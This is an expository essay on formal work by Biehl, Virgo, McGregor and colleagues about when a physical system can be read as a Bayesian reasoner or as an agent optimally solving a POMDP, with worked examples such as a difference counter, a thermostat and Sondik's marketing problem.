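# Biehl and Virgo on when a physical system can be interpreted as an agent

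## What do the two papers ask, and what do they take as given?

An agent, in the usual philosophical sense, is something that acts to achieve its goals based on what it believes. People are agents and stones are not, but there are many doubtful cases, such as bacteria, thermostats and chess programs. Physics alone does not settle them, because a complete physical description of a bacterium contains concentrations and reaction rates but no beliefs. Nathaniel Virgo of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, Martin Biehl, then at the company Araya in Tokyo, and Simon McGregor of the University of Sussex have tried to state mathematically how describing a system in terms of beliefs and goals relates to describing its physical states.

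Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, asked when it makes sense to describe a system as learning about its surroundings or trying to achieve something, "rather than merely being dynamically coupled to its environment". A stone in the sun is coupled to its environment, because its temperature tracks the sunshine, but hardly anyone would say it has beliefs about the weather. The 2021 paper deals only with learning. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals and actions, and used "agent" to mean a system together with a decision problem that an observer can consistently interpret the system as solving optimally.

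### Dennett's stances and the "as-if" approach

Both papers draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating something as an agent is a stance, a strategy that an observer adopts. Dennett (1971) introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. Taking the physical stance, the player would predict the move from the state of the hardware and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance, which Biehl and Virgo leave aside, the player would follow the program and assume that the machine works as designed. Taking the intentional stance, the player would ascribe information and goals to the computer, assume that it is rational, and expect the move that is best given the position on the board and the aim of checkmate. Dennett thought that the physical stance would work in principle but take an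 enormous amount of work, and that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned this tactic into a criterion. Any system is a believer in the full sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts a lot of its behaviour. This seems to make everything a believer, even a lectern, which behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excluded the lectern because the stance gives us no predictive power that we did not have before. He also considered Robert Nozick's objection that Martian physicists who could calculate the motion of every particle on Wall Street would not need the stance to predict us, so we might not be believers from their point of view. Dennett replied that such Martians would miss a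 real pattern. Indefinitely many different finger movements amount to ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and the market responds in the same way to all of them.

Biehl and Virgo in effect put the observer in the Martian's position. They suppose that we already know the system's physical dynamics, which they concede is a strong assumption, and ask whether we can assign meanings to its physical states so that the dynamics look like belief updating and decision-making. These meanings must be consistent over time. If an observer reads the present state as a certain belief, the observer's reading of the next state must be the belief a reasoner ought to hold after the evidence that arrived in between. The test doesn't include predictive gain, because an observer who knows the full dynamics can't predict the system any better by interpreting it as an agent.

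The advantage of this approach is that whether a particular reading is consistent has a definite mathematical answer, which doesn't depend on how clever the observer is. But the approach also removes Dennett's reason for excluding the lectern, because an object with one internal state, which only ever stays put, can consistently be given a very dull set of beliefs and goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) face a similar difficulty with their later framework in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They say it is missing a crucial component, Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

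The two papers belong to a line of work on "as-if" agency that McGregor began in 2016 and 2017. As McGregor and colleagues describe it, the approach compares a system's physical behaviour with the prescriptions of a formal theory of rationality. If the system's effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that the theory prescribes, given certain cognitive parameters, then the system is an as-if agent relative to that theory and those parameters. The approach leaves open whether "true" agency needs something more. A theorist can therefore say in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent without first settling the long-running philosophical dispute over whether it is one.

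In *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, McGregor and Chrisley (2020) give some reason to think that such descriptions are more than a human habit. They imagine a scientist with no notion of minds who studies a blob. In each trial a rolling ball falls from one of two chutes, and in over 90% of trials the blob ends up under that chute. In a further trial, a lead-lined box closes around the ball, and a magnetic field inside diverts it to the other chute. Because no information about the diversion can reach the blob, the scientist's best prediction is that the blob will head for the chute the ball would have fallen from without the field. Using only physical reasoning, the scientist has in effect predicted the blob's behavior from a goal and a false belief. The argument is heuristic and rests on a thought experiment, but it shows why a theory of this kind has to allow for false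 beliefs.

McGregor's earlier versions of this approach compared a system's outward behaviour with a theory of rationality. The 2021 paper by Virgo and colleagues instead gave meanings to the system's internal states and required those meanings to be consistent from one moment to the next.

### Machines, hidden states and beliefs

The theory models a physical system as a *machine*, which consists of a set $M$ of internal states, a set $I$ of inputs, and a rule $\mu$ for moving between states. At each step, a machine in state $m$ receives an input $i$ and moves to state $m'$ with probability $\mu(m' \mid i, m)$. The machine is deterministic if, for every $m$ and $i$, a single next state has probability 1. A *Moore machine* also has a set $O$ of outputs and a function $\omega$ that determines the output $\omega(m)$ from the current state alone. In the 2022 paper, only the transitions can be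 random.

A small controller at a river sluice, for example, has the water gauge readings "high" and "low" as its inputs. Its internal states are the possible contents of its memory, and its outputs are "close the gate" and "leave it open". The rule $\mu$ describes how each reading changes the memory, and $\omega$ describes which memory contents go with closing the gate. So far, this describes only the controller's mechanism.

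The observer supplies a set $H$ of *hidden states*, the possible conditions of the world that the machine supposedly has beliefs about. For the sluice these might be "flood" and "normal" upstream. The observer also supplies the *interpretation map* $\psi$, which assigns to each machine state $m$ a *belief*, meaning a probability distribution over $H$. The number $\psi(h \mid m)$ is the probability that the machine, under this interpretation, gives to hidden state $h$ when its memory is in state $m$. The map is deterministic and returns the whole distribution, not a hidden state sampled from it. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), which builds on the same idea, says that the choice of map belongs to the observer and not to the system.

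Finally, the *model* $\kappa$ is the assumptions about how the world works that the observer attributes to the machine. If the hidden state is $h$ and the machine takes action $a$ from a set $A$ of actions, then $\kappa(h', i \mid h, a)$ is the probability that the next hidden state will be $h'$ and the next input $i$. The 2021 paper has no actions, so its model is $\kappa(h', i \mid h)$. Neither the hidden states nor the model need match anything real. An observer could interpret the controller as holding beliefs about floods even if the gauge were in a laboratory tank.

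Beliefs must change with evidence, and the standard for how they should change is Bayes' rule:

$$\Pr(h \mid i) = \frac{\Pr(i \mid h)\,\Pr(h)}{\Pr(i)}$$

The probability of a hypothesis after the evidence equals its earlier probability, multiplied by how strongly the hypothesis led one to expect the evidence, and divided by how likely the evidence was overall. Rivers rise and fall, however, so the quantity in question may itself move between one reading and the next. *Bayesian filtering* is the repeated use of Bayes' rule on such a moving target. If $b$ is the current belief, $a$ the action and $i$ the input that follows, the new belief $f(b,a,i)$ gives to each hidden state $h'$ the probability

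$$f(b,a,i)(h') = \frac{\sum_{h} \kappa(h', i \mid h, a)\, b(h)}{\sum_{h,\,h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, a)\, b(h)}$$

The numerator adds up all the ways in which the world could have moved to $h'$ and produced the input $i$, each weighted by the current belief about where the world started. The denominator is the total probability of the input, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. (The formula has no value when the denominator is zero, a case that turns out to matter.)

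An example with invented numbers for the sluice shows both parts. Suppose that, under the model, the river stays in its present condition from one step to the next with probability 0.9, the gauge reads correctly with probability 0.8, and the initial belief in a flood is 0.5. One "high" reading raises that belief to 0.8. The river may change before the second reading, so the belief falls to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, and a second "high" reading then raises it to about 0.92. If the model assumed that the river never changes, the same two readings would raise the belief to about 0.94. An observer can interpret the controller as a filter with the original model only if $\psi$ assigns a flood probability of about 0.92 to the memory state that results from the two "high" readings. The consistency equation in the 2021 paper is the general form of this requirement.

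### Goals as decision problems

Updating beliefs well is not enough for agency because, as Biehl and Virgo point out, a Bayesian reasoner has no goal and no actions that it could rationally take towards one. To add both, they use a standard object in the theory of planning, the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has hidden states $H$, actions $A$, inputs $I$, a model $\kappa$ of the kind just described, and a reward function $r$. The number $r(h,a)$ measures how good it is to take action $a$ when the hidden state is $h$. The process is "partially observable" because the decision-maker sees only the inputs and must infer the hidden state from them.

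The goal is to make the total reward over an unlimited future as large as possible on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r(h_t, a_t)\right], \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now.

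In a POMDP, an *optimal policy* $\pi^*$ can be a function from beliefs to actions. It does not need the entire history of inputs and actions, because a belief kept up to date by Bayesian filtering contains all the information in that history that is relevant to the future. This is why POMDPs suit Biehl and Virgo's purpose. Once an observer has a way to interpret machine states as beliefs, the theory specifies the action that a rational agent with those beliefs would take.

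To find the policy one first works out how much each belief is worth. The value $V^*(b)$ is the largest expected discounted reward obtainable from belief $b$ onwards, and it satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

$$V^*(b) = \max_{a} \left[\, \sum_{h} b(h)\, r(h,a) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{i,\,h,\,h'} \kappa(h', i \mid h, a)\, b(h)\; V^*\big(f(b,a,i)\big) \right]$$

The first sum is the expected immediate reward of action $a$ under the agent's belief about the hidden state. The second sum averages the value of the belief that the agent would hold after each possible next input, weighted by the probability of that input. The factor $\gamma$ discounts this value by one step. The maximum is taken over actions, and $\pi^*(b)$ is the action for which the two parts together are largest. Because the second part depends on the updated belief, the equation also accounts for the value of information. An action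 with a poor immediate reward can still be optimal if it tends to produce a revealing input.

Suppose that closing the sluice gate has a reward of 1 in a flood and −2 otherwise, perhaps because of lost power generation, and that leaving it open has a reward of 0. Suppose also that the gate affects neither the river upstream nor the gauge. The second sum is then the same for both actions, so the optimal action depends only on the immediate reward. With belief $b$ in a flood, closing has an expected reward of $b - 2(1-b) = 3b - 2$, which is positive when $b$ exceeds two thirds. The optimal policy therefore leaves the gate open at 0.5 and closes it at 0.8, the belief after a single "high" reading.

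### What the definitions presuppose

Biehl and Virgo assume that somebody has already drawn the boundary between the machine and its surroundings and sorted what crosses it into inputs and outputs. They mention attempts by others to find such boundaries in cellular automata and in systems of stochastic differential equations, but do not rely on them. The assumption is harmless for a robot's control computer, but for a bacterial colony or a company, deciding where the boundary lies may be most of the difficulty.

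The assumption that the observer knows $\mu$ completely is also stronger than it looks. Virgo and colleagues note that one can in principle measure a machine's transitions, so whether a given interpretation exists is an empirical question. But an observer who has only watched the system for a while, in one environment, does not know $\mu$ completely. The observer does not need to know the true environment, because consistency depends only on the machine and the model attributed to it.

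Time moves in discrete steps. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that Moore machines are far from the most general systems one could consider, but argue that they are general enough to represent the digital computers that control most artificial agents.

The requirement of exact Bayesian updating is more restrictive. Both definitions exclude any system that only approximates Bayes' rule, however closely, and so presumably exclude most brains and many engineered filters. The free energy principle, a body of theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, also treats internal states as encoding beliefs, but it allows approximate inference. Biehl and Virgo accept the narrower scope in return for simpler concepts.

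Finally, rationality means maximising expected discounted reward, and a system that only comes close does not count as rational. Defining rationality in terms of reward affects what the theory attributes to a system. McGregor and colleagues later replaced reward with the probability that a "success" event happens at least once, and found that this changes the rule for updating attributed beliefs.

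Biehl and Virgo describe their proposal as an example of the kind of definition they are looking for. They say they made these commitments for the sake of precision, not because they find them realistic, and they suspect that each has alternatives that would lead to other notions of agent. They also don't argue that all agents are rational, or even that all agents have beliefs and goals. So their proposal isn't undermined if something that is clearly an agent, such as a forgetful person, fails the definition. Cases where something meets the definition but nobody would want to call it an agent are harder to dismiss.

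## When can a system's states be read as beliefs?

Once an observer has chosen hidden states, a model and an interpretation map, a single formula tests whether they fit the machine's dynamics. Virgo and colleagues call it the consistency equation. For a machine with discrete states and inputs, it must hold for every hidden state $h'$ and for every move from a state $m$ to a state $m'$ that the machine can make on an input $i$, that is, whenever $\mu(m' \mid i, m) > 0$:

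$$\sum_{h} \psi(h \mid m)\,\kappa(h', i \mid h) \;=\; p(i \mid m)\,\psi(h' \mid m')$$

On the left, $\psi(h \mid m)$ is the belief before the input arrives, and $\kappa(h', i \mid h)$ is the probability, under the attributed model, that a world in state $h$ will move to $h'$ and produce $i$. Summing their product over all $h$ gives the prior probability that the next input will be $i$ and the next hidden state $h'$. On the right, $p(i \mid m)$ is the prior probability of the input alone, which is the left side summed over all $h'$. The last factor, $\psi(h' \mid m')$, is the belief that the map assigns to the machine's new state, $m'$.

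If $p(i \mid m)$ is positive, dividing by it gives the Bayesian filtering formula without the action. In ordinary filtering, a statistician calculates the posterior belief from the prior. Here, the machine's physics determines the next state, and the observer looks up the belief attached to that state. The equation requires this belief to be the one the statistician would have calculated.

The equation covers a single step, but Virgo and colleagues prove that if a deterministic machine satisfies it, then after any sequence of inputs possible under the reading, the belief attached to the machine's state is the correct posterior given the whole sequence. They expect the same to hold for random machines.

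### The difference counter

One of the paper's examples is a machine that stores a single whole number $k$. Each input is either +1 or −1, and the machine adds it to $k$. If $k$ starts at zero, it equals the number of +1s so far minus the number of −1s.

An observer can read this counter as working out which of two coins somebody is tossing. The first coin gives +1 with probability 0.75, the second with probability 0.25, and nobody ever swaps them. The interpretation map is

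$$\psi(\text{first coin} \mid k) = \frac{3^k}{1 + 3^k}$$

which corrects the formula printed in the paper's appendix, where the probabilities of the two coins add up to only one half. The belief in the first coin is 0.5 at $k = 0$, 0.75 at $k = 1$ and 0.9 at $k = 2$.

We can check the step from 1 to 2, where the belief starts at 0.75 and the input is +1. The probability that the coin is the first one and gives +1 is $0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.5625$. The probability that it is the second one and gives +1 is $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$. The total probability of the input is therefore 0.625, and the new belief should be $0.5625 / 0.625 = 0.9$, which is what the map assigns to $k = 2$. The same check works for every step, because a +1 is three times as likely from the first coin as from the second and so triples the odds, while a −1 divides them by three. The machine only needs to store the difference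 between the number of +1s and the number of −1s, because two +1s and one −1 favour the first coin as strongly as 101 +1s and 100 −1s.

The match has to be exact. Suppose the counter had limited memory and could not count past 2. One more +1 should raise the belief to 27/28, or about 0.96, but the machine would stay in the state that means 0.9, so the interpretation would fail.

### One machine, many readings

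Nothing in the counter refers to the number 0.75. If the observer supposes instead that the coins give +1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, each +1 multiplies the odds by nine, and $k = 1$ means 90% confidence in the first coin instead of 75%. This reading is just as consistent as the old one. The observer can also choose a different meaning for $k = 0$. With the original coins, it could mean odds of one to three for the first coin instead of even odds, and $k = 1$ would then mean even odds.

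Readings of one machine can also differ in what the beliefs are about. Another machine in the paper keeps separate tallies of the +1s and the −1s. It can be read as estimating the bias of a single coin, whose probability of giving +1 may be anything between 0 and 1. But the two tallies determine their difference, so the simpler counter's two-coin reading also applies to this machine. The two readings can attribute different predictions to it. If both tallies start at 1 and the first two inputs are +1, the probability that the next input will be +1 is 0.75 under the single-coin reading and 0.7 under the two-coin reading.

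The single-coin reading uses a conjugate prior, a family of distributions in which Bayesian updating of one member always gives another member. Virgo and colleagues show that every conjugate prior gives a deterministic machine with a consistent reading. Virgo (2023), in *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering*, similarly treats the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, as a machine whose states are the parameters of bell-shaped belief distributions.

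Examining the counter more closely won't reveal which reading is correct. Virgo and colleagues leave open that something outside the machine might, for example if its designer intended one reading or evolution selected for it. That seems right for a device somebody built to identify coins, but the choice of reading then depends on the device's history, which the consistency equation doesn't include.

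### When the impossible happens

The smallest example in the 2021 paper is a machine with three states, $m_0$, $m_1$ and $m_2$, and two inputs, $i_1$ and $i_2$. From $m_0$, $i_1$ leads to $m_1$ and $i_2$ leads to $m_2$. In $m_1$, another $i_1$ leaves the machine where it is, but $i_2$ makes it jump at random. The state $m_2$ mirrors this, with $i_2$ leaving the machine where it is and $i_1$ making it jump at random.

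The observer supposes that the world is in one of two hidden states, which never changes, and that the first always produces $i_1$ and the second always produces $i_2$. State $m_0$ means even odds between the two, $m_1$ means certainty that the world is in the first hidden state, and $m_2$ means certainty that it is in the second. The input $i_2$ is therefore subjectively impossible in $m_1$, meaning that the attributed belief and model give it probability zero. It may still arrive, because the model may be wrong. Both sides of the consistency equation are zero for this input, so the equation holds whichever state the machine moves to.

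Bayes' rule does not define a new belief when the machine receives an input that its model ruled out. Virgo and colleagues accept any new belief in this case, even one that the machine reaches at random. They compare this to logic, where a contradiction entails every proposition. They also mention stricter options, such as leaving some machine states without a belief or accepting only models that never rule out an input.

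If the consistency equation exempts inputs that the current belief rules out, every deterministic machine with at least two states has a non-trivial interpretation. An observer can construct one by choosing one input for each state and treating the hidden states as copies of the machine's own states. In the model, the chosen input always arrives and the hidden state then changes just as the machine does. Each machine state is read as certainty about its own copy. If the chosen input arrives, the machine moves to the state with the correct new belief. Any other input was subjectively impossible, so the equation doesn't constrain what happens next. An observer can therefore read a light switch as permanently certain that someone is about to press it, and a week without a press would not make the reading inconsistent. We learn very little from the existence of an interpretation unless we also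 ask how often it relies on this exemption.

### Machines that have only trivial interpretations

Machines that change state randomly are much harder to interpret. Virgo and colleagues prove that if a discrete machine can move from any state to any state under every input, so that $\mu(m' \mid i, m)$ is always positive, then it has only trivial interpretations, in which all its states carry the same belief.

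The proof is short. Pick any state $m$. The probabilities $p(i \mid m)$ add up to one over all inputs, so at least one input $i$ has a positive probability. For that input we can divide the consistency equation by $p(i \mid m)$:

$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_{h} \psi(h \mid m)\,\kappa(h', i \mid h)}{p(i \mid m)}$$

By assumption, the machine can move from $m$ to any $m'$ on this input, so the equation holds for every $m'$. Since $m'$ does not appear on the right-hand side, the left-hand side must be the same for every $m'$. Every state therefore carries the same belief, which is the only correct posterior given the evidence.

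For consistency, it matters only whether a transition has zero probability, so a very rare error rules out as many readings as a frequent one. Suppose that at each step every bit of a computer's memory has an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of flipping. The computer can then get from any memory state to any other in one step, so strictly speaking no reading that gives its states different beliefs is consistent, however well its program does Bayesian statistics. It is reasonable to interpret the program as written and ignore the hardware noise, but the observer is then interpreting an idealisation of the physical system.

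### Consistent but wrong

Suppose the inputs to the difference counter alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. The two-coin reading is still consistent. The belief in the first coin keeps moving from 0.5 to 0.75 and back, and the attributed beliefs never reflect the pattern, because the attributed model treats successive tosses as independent. Consistency depends only on the machine and the model, so moving a machine to a new environment leaves all its readings consistent, though beliefs that were accurate in the old environment may be false in the new one.

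The free energy principle takes its model from the true environment. In *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), the "generative model", which corresponds roughly to $\kappa$, is the probability distribution over the states or paths of the actual system. The versions that Virgo and colleagues examined start from the stationary distribution of the system and its surroundings, which stays the same over time. For each sensory state, the theorist pairs the average internal state with the average external state. An internal state then encodes a bell-shaped belief centred on the external state it is paired with. If the surroundings behaved differently, the same internal state could be paired with a different external state and encode a different belief.

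In 2021 Virgo and colleagues cited as an advantage of their approach that it doesn't assume stationarity. That advantage is now smaller, because Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, reformulated the free energy principle in terms of whole trajectories, without assuming a steady state. The two sides still disagree about where the model comes from, though Virgo's group saw some merit in the other view and suggested that the model closest to the true environment could perhaps count as the best of the consistent ones.

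### Regulators and what they can be said to believe

A consistent model can be false, so we want to know when a system also has a consistent reading that uses the true model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, from August 2025, by Virgo, Biehl, Manuel Baltieri and Matteo Capucci, answers this for systems that keep something within bounds. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby had argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. Their proof covered only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", and researchers in artificial life have since produced many systems that do their jobs with no apparent model. The 2025 theorem covers all regulators by changing what it means to have a model.

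Their version replaces probabilities with sets. A belief is the set of states that the environment might be in. After the machine gives an output and receives an input, its new belief must contain every state that is still possible, meaning every state that some state in the old set could have led to while producing that input. The new belief may also contain other states, so a machine that forgets some of what it has learned can still meet this condition, whereas the 2021 equation would exclude it.

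Both the machine and its environment are deterministic here. The observer specifies a *good set* $G$ of acceptable pairs $(m, y)$, where $m$ is the machine's state and $y$ is the environment's state. For example, $G$ might contain all the pairs in which a room, or an animal's own body, is warm enough. A set of pairs is *forward-closed* if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The machine is a good regulator if $G$ contains a non-empty forward-closed set $R$.

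A thermostat example with invented numbers shows how beliefs follow from this. The room warms one degree per step when the heating is on and cools one degree when it is off. After each change, the thermostat receives "cold" at 19 degrees or below, "middling" at 20, and "warm" at 21 or above. "Cold" switches the heating on, "warm" switches it off, and "middling" leaves it unchanged. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heating on, the system cycles through four pairs of heating state and temperature: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, and off at 20. These four pairs form a forward-closed set, and they all lie within the good set of 19 to 21 degrees.

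The belief attached to each thermostat state is the set of temperatures that occur with it in the cycle. "On" means that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and "off" means that it is at 20 or 21. Suppose the thermostat is on and receives "warm". A room at 19 would have warmed to 20 and produced "middling", so the room must have been at 20 and is now at 21. The thermostat switches off, and the belief attached to "off" includes 21. It also includes 20, which the evidence has ruled out, but the definition permits this loss of information.

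The lemma behind the theorem generalises the example. For any set $R$ of pairs, let the belief attached to $m$ be

$$\psi(m) = \{\, y : (m, y) \in R \,\}$$

The lemma is that $R$ is forward-closed if and only if these beliefs update consistently, with the true environment as the model. Suppose first that $R$ is forward-closed, and take any $y$ in $\psi(m)$, so that $(m, y)$ is in $R$. Let the environment move from $y$ to $y'$ and produce the input $i$, which takes the machine to $m'$. Then $(m', y')$ is also in $R$, so $y'$ is in $\psi(m')$. This holds for every $y$ in $\psi(m)$ that could have produced $i$, so the new belief contains every state that is still possible. Conversely, suppose the new belief always contains every state that is still possible. Then whenever $(m, y)$ is in $R$, the next environment state $y'$ is in $\psi(m')$, so $(m', y')$ is in $R$ and the system never leaves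 $R$.

$R$ lies within the good set exactly when every environment state that the machine considers possible, on this reading, is acceptable. This gives the theorem that a machine is a good regulator if and only if an observer can read it as having consistent beliefs about its environment and as always believing that the environment's state is acceptable. The observer may prefer a simpler model to the true one. A regulator may also have several suitable sets $R$, each of which gives it different beliefs.

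Earlier in 2025, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, by Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, reached a related result from control theory. The internal model principle holds that, under certain assumptions, a controller that can cancel out a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. The model is a simplified copy in which each controller state corresponds to a group of environment states, and the two change in step. The paper shows that one can consistently read each controller state as the belief that the environment is somewhere in the corresponding group. These beliefs are unusually simple, because the groups never overlap and the principle assumes that a controller which has reached its target runs without responding to its inputs. The result doesn't cover the thermostat, which needs its readings throughout the cycle and has two beliefs that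 both include 20 degrees.

The good regulator theorem has no exceptions, so it applies even to a doorstop, which in effect has one state, one input and one output, and does its job by staying where it is. However complicated the set $R$ is, there is only one machine state to attach it to, so the doorstop's belief is always $R$. On this reading, the doorstop can be certain that the world is in $R$ now and will therefore be in $R$ at the next step, and it never learns anything. This interpretation is trivial, and *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* advises against taking it too seriously. The paper contrasts the doorstop with a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, and whose attributed beliefs we would expect to reflect real knowledge of the case. Many of the artificial-life systems that seemed to refute Conant and Ashby probably lie in between. The thermostat does too,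 since it has two different beliefs, but the theorem provides no scale for judging whether it is closer to the doorstop or the detective.

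## When can a system be read as pursuing a goal?

The beliefs an observer attributes to a coin counter or a thermostat don't explain why it does one thing rather than another. To explain this, Biehl and Virgo attribute a decision problem to the machine. The observer picks an interpretation map $\psi$ and a POMDP whose actions are the machine's outputs and whose observations are its inputs. In the July 2025 revision of their paper, the POMDP and $\psi$ form an interpretation of the machine as solving the POMDP if they meet one condition on beliefs and another on outputs.

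The condition on beliefs is the 2021 consistency equation with an action in it. For every hidden state $h'$ and every move from $m$ to $m'$ that the machine can make on input $i$,

$$\sum_{h} \psi(h \mid m)\,\kappa(h', i \mid h, \omega(m)) \;=\; p(i \mid m)\,\psi(h' \mid m')$$

where $p(i \mid m)$ is again the left side summed over all $h'$. The only new element is the machine's output $\omega(m)$, which can now affect both the hidden state and the input that follows. A doctor who sees a fever fall should draw a different conclusion if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fevers. If only one action is available, the equation reduces to the old one.

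The condition on outputs is that in every state the machine does what the optimal policy prescribes for the belief attached to that state:

$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m))$$

On this proposal, an agent is a machine together with such an interpretation. Whether a machine is an agent therefore depends on which POMDP the observer has in mind, and one machine may have interpretations under several.

### Why the two conditions fit together

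The Bellman equation, which determines the optimal policy, assumes that the decision-maker updates its beliefs by Bayesian filtering. If the beliefs attributed to the machine changed in some other way, the action given by the policy might be a poor choice for that machine.

Proposition 1 in the paper rules this out. Suppose that the machine is in state $m$ and receives an input $i$ to which the interpretation gives positive probability. Then for every state $m'$ that the machine can move to,

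$$\psi(m') = f\big(\psi(m),\, \pi^*(\psi(m)),\, i\big)$$

where $f$ is the filtering formula. The proof is a substitution. Dividing the condition on beliefs by $p(i \mid m)$ gives the filtering formula with $\omega(m)$ as the action, and the condition on outputs lets us replace $\omega(m)$ with $\pi^*(\psi(m))$. It follows that $V^*(\psi(m))$ is the value of being in machine state $m$, and that the machine's outputs are an optimal policy over its own states.

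The proposition concerns only the action the machine takes. In state $m$ it always outputs $\omega(m)$, so the observer can't tell from its transitions how its beliefs would have changed after a different output. The observer can attribute to the machine almost any beliefs about the other actions, provided that none of those actions is better than $\omega(m)$ under those beliefs.

As in 2021, the machine may move anywhere after a subjectively impossible input. But the condition on outputs still applies wherever it lands.

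### Unseen rewards and spare states

The machine never observes the rewards of the POMDP. Its inputs come from the model $\kappa$, and the reward function $r$ is used only to calculate which action is best. The sluice controller's gauge, for example, doesn't show the penalty for closing the gate needlessly, but its rule of closing the gate when the flood probability exceeds two thirds already takes the rewards into account. Even for a rat that gets food when it presses a lever, the food would be an input, and the reward would be a separate number that the observer assigns to the situation.

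The hidden states need not exist physically, so the rewards need not either. The machine's behaviour also cannot determine the rewards uniquely, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The definition also allows several machine states to share one belief. Suppose the sluice controller has a spare memory bit that records whether the last maintenance visit was on a weekday. Two memory states that differ only in this bit can both represent a flood probability of 0.8. The spare bit could even flip at random, because the condition on beliefs requires only that every state the machine might move to represent the correct posterior. But states that share a belief must produce the same output, because $\pi^*$ gives one action for each belief.

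### Sondik's marketing problem

To show that their definition can be met, Biehl and Virgo build a machine from a POMDP that Sondik (1978), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*, had already solved. The story behind it, as Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, tells it, is about a manufacturer that can't see whether consumers prefer its brand. Hidden state 1 is that they do, and hidden state 2 is that they don't. Action 1 is to market a luxury version of the product and action 2 is to market a standard version. The manufacturer then observes a purchase (input 1) or no purchase (input 2). Biehl and Virgo give only the numbers:

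| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of moving from hidden state 1 to 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Probability of moving from hidden state 2 to 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Probability of input 1 if the new hidden state is 1 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| Probability of input 1 if the new hidden state is 2 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Reward in hidden state 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward in hidden state 2 | −4 | −3 |

The machine's state $m$ is a number between 0 and 1, which the interpretation map reads as the probability of hidden state 1. The output is 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and 2 from there up. A fixed formula for each output and input determines the next state, so the machine is deterministic. If it starts at 0.5 and receives the inputs 2, 2 and 1, it does the following:

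| State $m$ | Output | Next input | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 2 | 0.105 |
| 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 0.227 |
| 0.227 | 2 | | |

We can derive the first step from the table of probabilities. The machine starts at even odds and gives output 2, so the new hidden state is 1 with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.45$ and 2 with probability 0.55. Input 2 has probability 0.1 in hidden state 1 and 0.6 in hidden state 2, so the joint probabilities are $0.45 \times 0.1 = 0.045$ and $0.55 \times 0.6 = 0.33$. After input 2, the belief in hidden state 1 should therefore be $0.045 / (0.045 + 0.33) = 0.12$, which is the state that the machine's formula gives. The same calculation with a general $m$ reproduces all of the machine's formulas, so the condition on beliefs holds exactly.

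For the condition on outputs, Biehl and Virgo rely on Sondik's proof that the policy is optimal. They don't give the discount factor, which is 0.9 according to Hansen. With that factor, and with the last two rows of the printed table read as rewards, as the paper labels them, the optimal policy is nearly the reverse of the machine's, with action 1 above a belief of about 0.19 and action 2 below it. The likely explanation is a change of sign, because Sondik posed the problem in terms of costs. If the numbers are costs to be minimized, action 1 is best at low values of $m$, but the switch comes at about 0.164 instead of the machine's 0.1188. The remaining gap seems to come from two entries for action 1, where Hansen's version has 4/5 and the table has 1/5. One is for staying in hidden state 1, and the other is for input 1 in that state. With Hansen's values, read as costs, the switch comes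 at about 0.119.

The example can be repaired by keeping the printed probabilities, reversing the signs of the rewards and moving the machine's switch to 0.164, which changes the output at 0.12 in the trace to 1. The definition doesn't depend on this example. For any POMDP with an optimal policy, one can build a machine whose states are the beliefs themselves, whose transitions follow the filtering formula and whose outputs follow the policy. Biehl and Virgo's definition covers this machine, as well as machines whose states only represent beliefs.

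### Every finite deterministic machine qualifies

The definition also covers every deterministic Moore machine with finitely many states and inputs, including the many that nobody designed to solve anything. Biehl and Virgo do not state this result, but it follows from their definition in a few lines.

Write $g(i, m)$ for the state that the machine moves to from $m$ on input $i$. As in the light-switch reading of the previous section, the hidden states are copies of the machine's own states, and each machine state means certainty about its copy. In the attributed model, every input is equally likely whatever the machine does, and the hidden state then changes just as the machine would:

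$$\kappa(h', i \mid h, a) = \begin{cases} 1/|I| & \text{if } h' = g(i, h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $|I|$ is the number of inputs. The reward $r(h, a)$ is 1 if $a = \omega(h)$ and 0 otherwise, so the attributed goal is to give exactly the outputs the machine gives.

Both conditions hold. A reasoner who is certain that the hidden state is $m$ and receives $i$ should become certain that it is now $g(i, m)$, and the machine moves to the state that represents this belief. Actions don't affect the hidden state or later inputs, so the only optimal action is the one with the highest immediate reward, $\omega(m)$.

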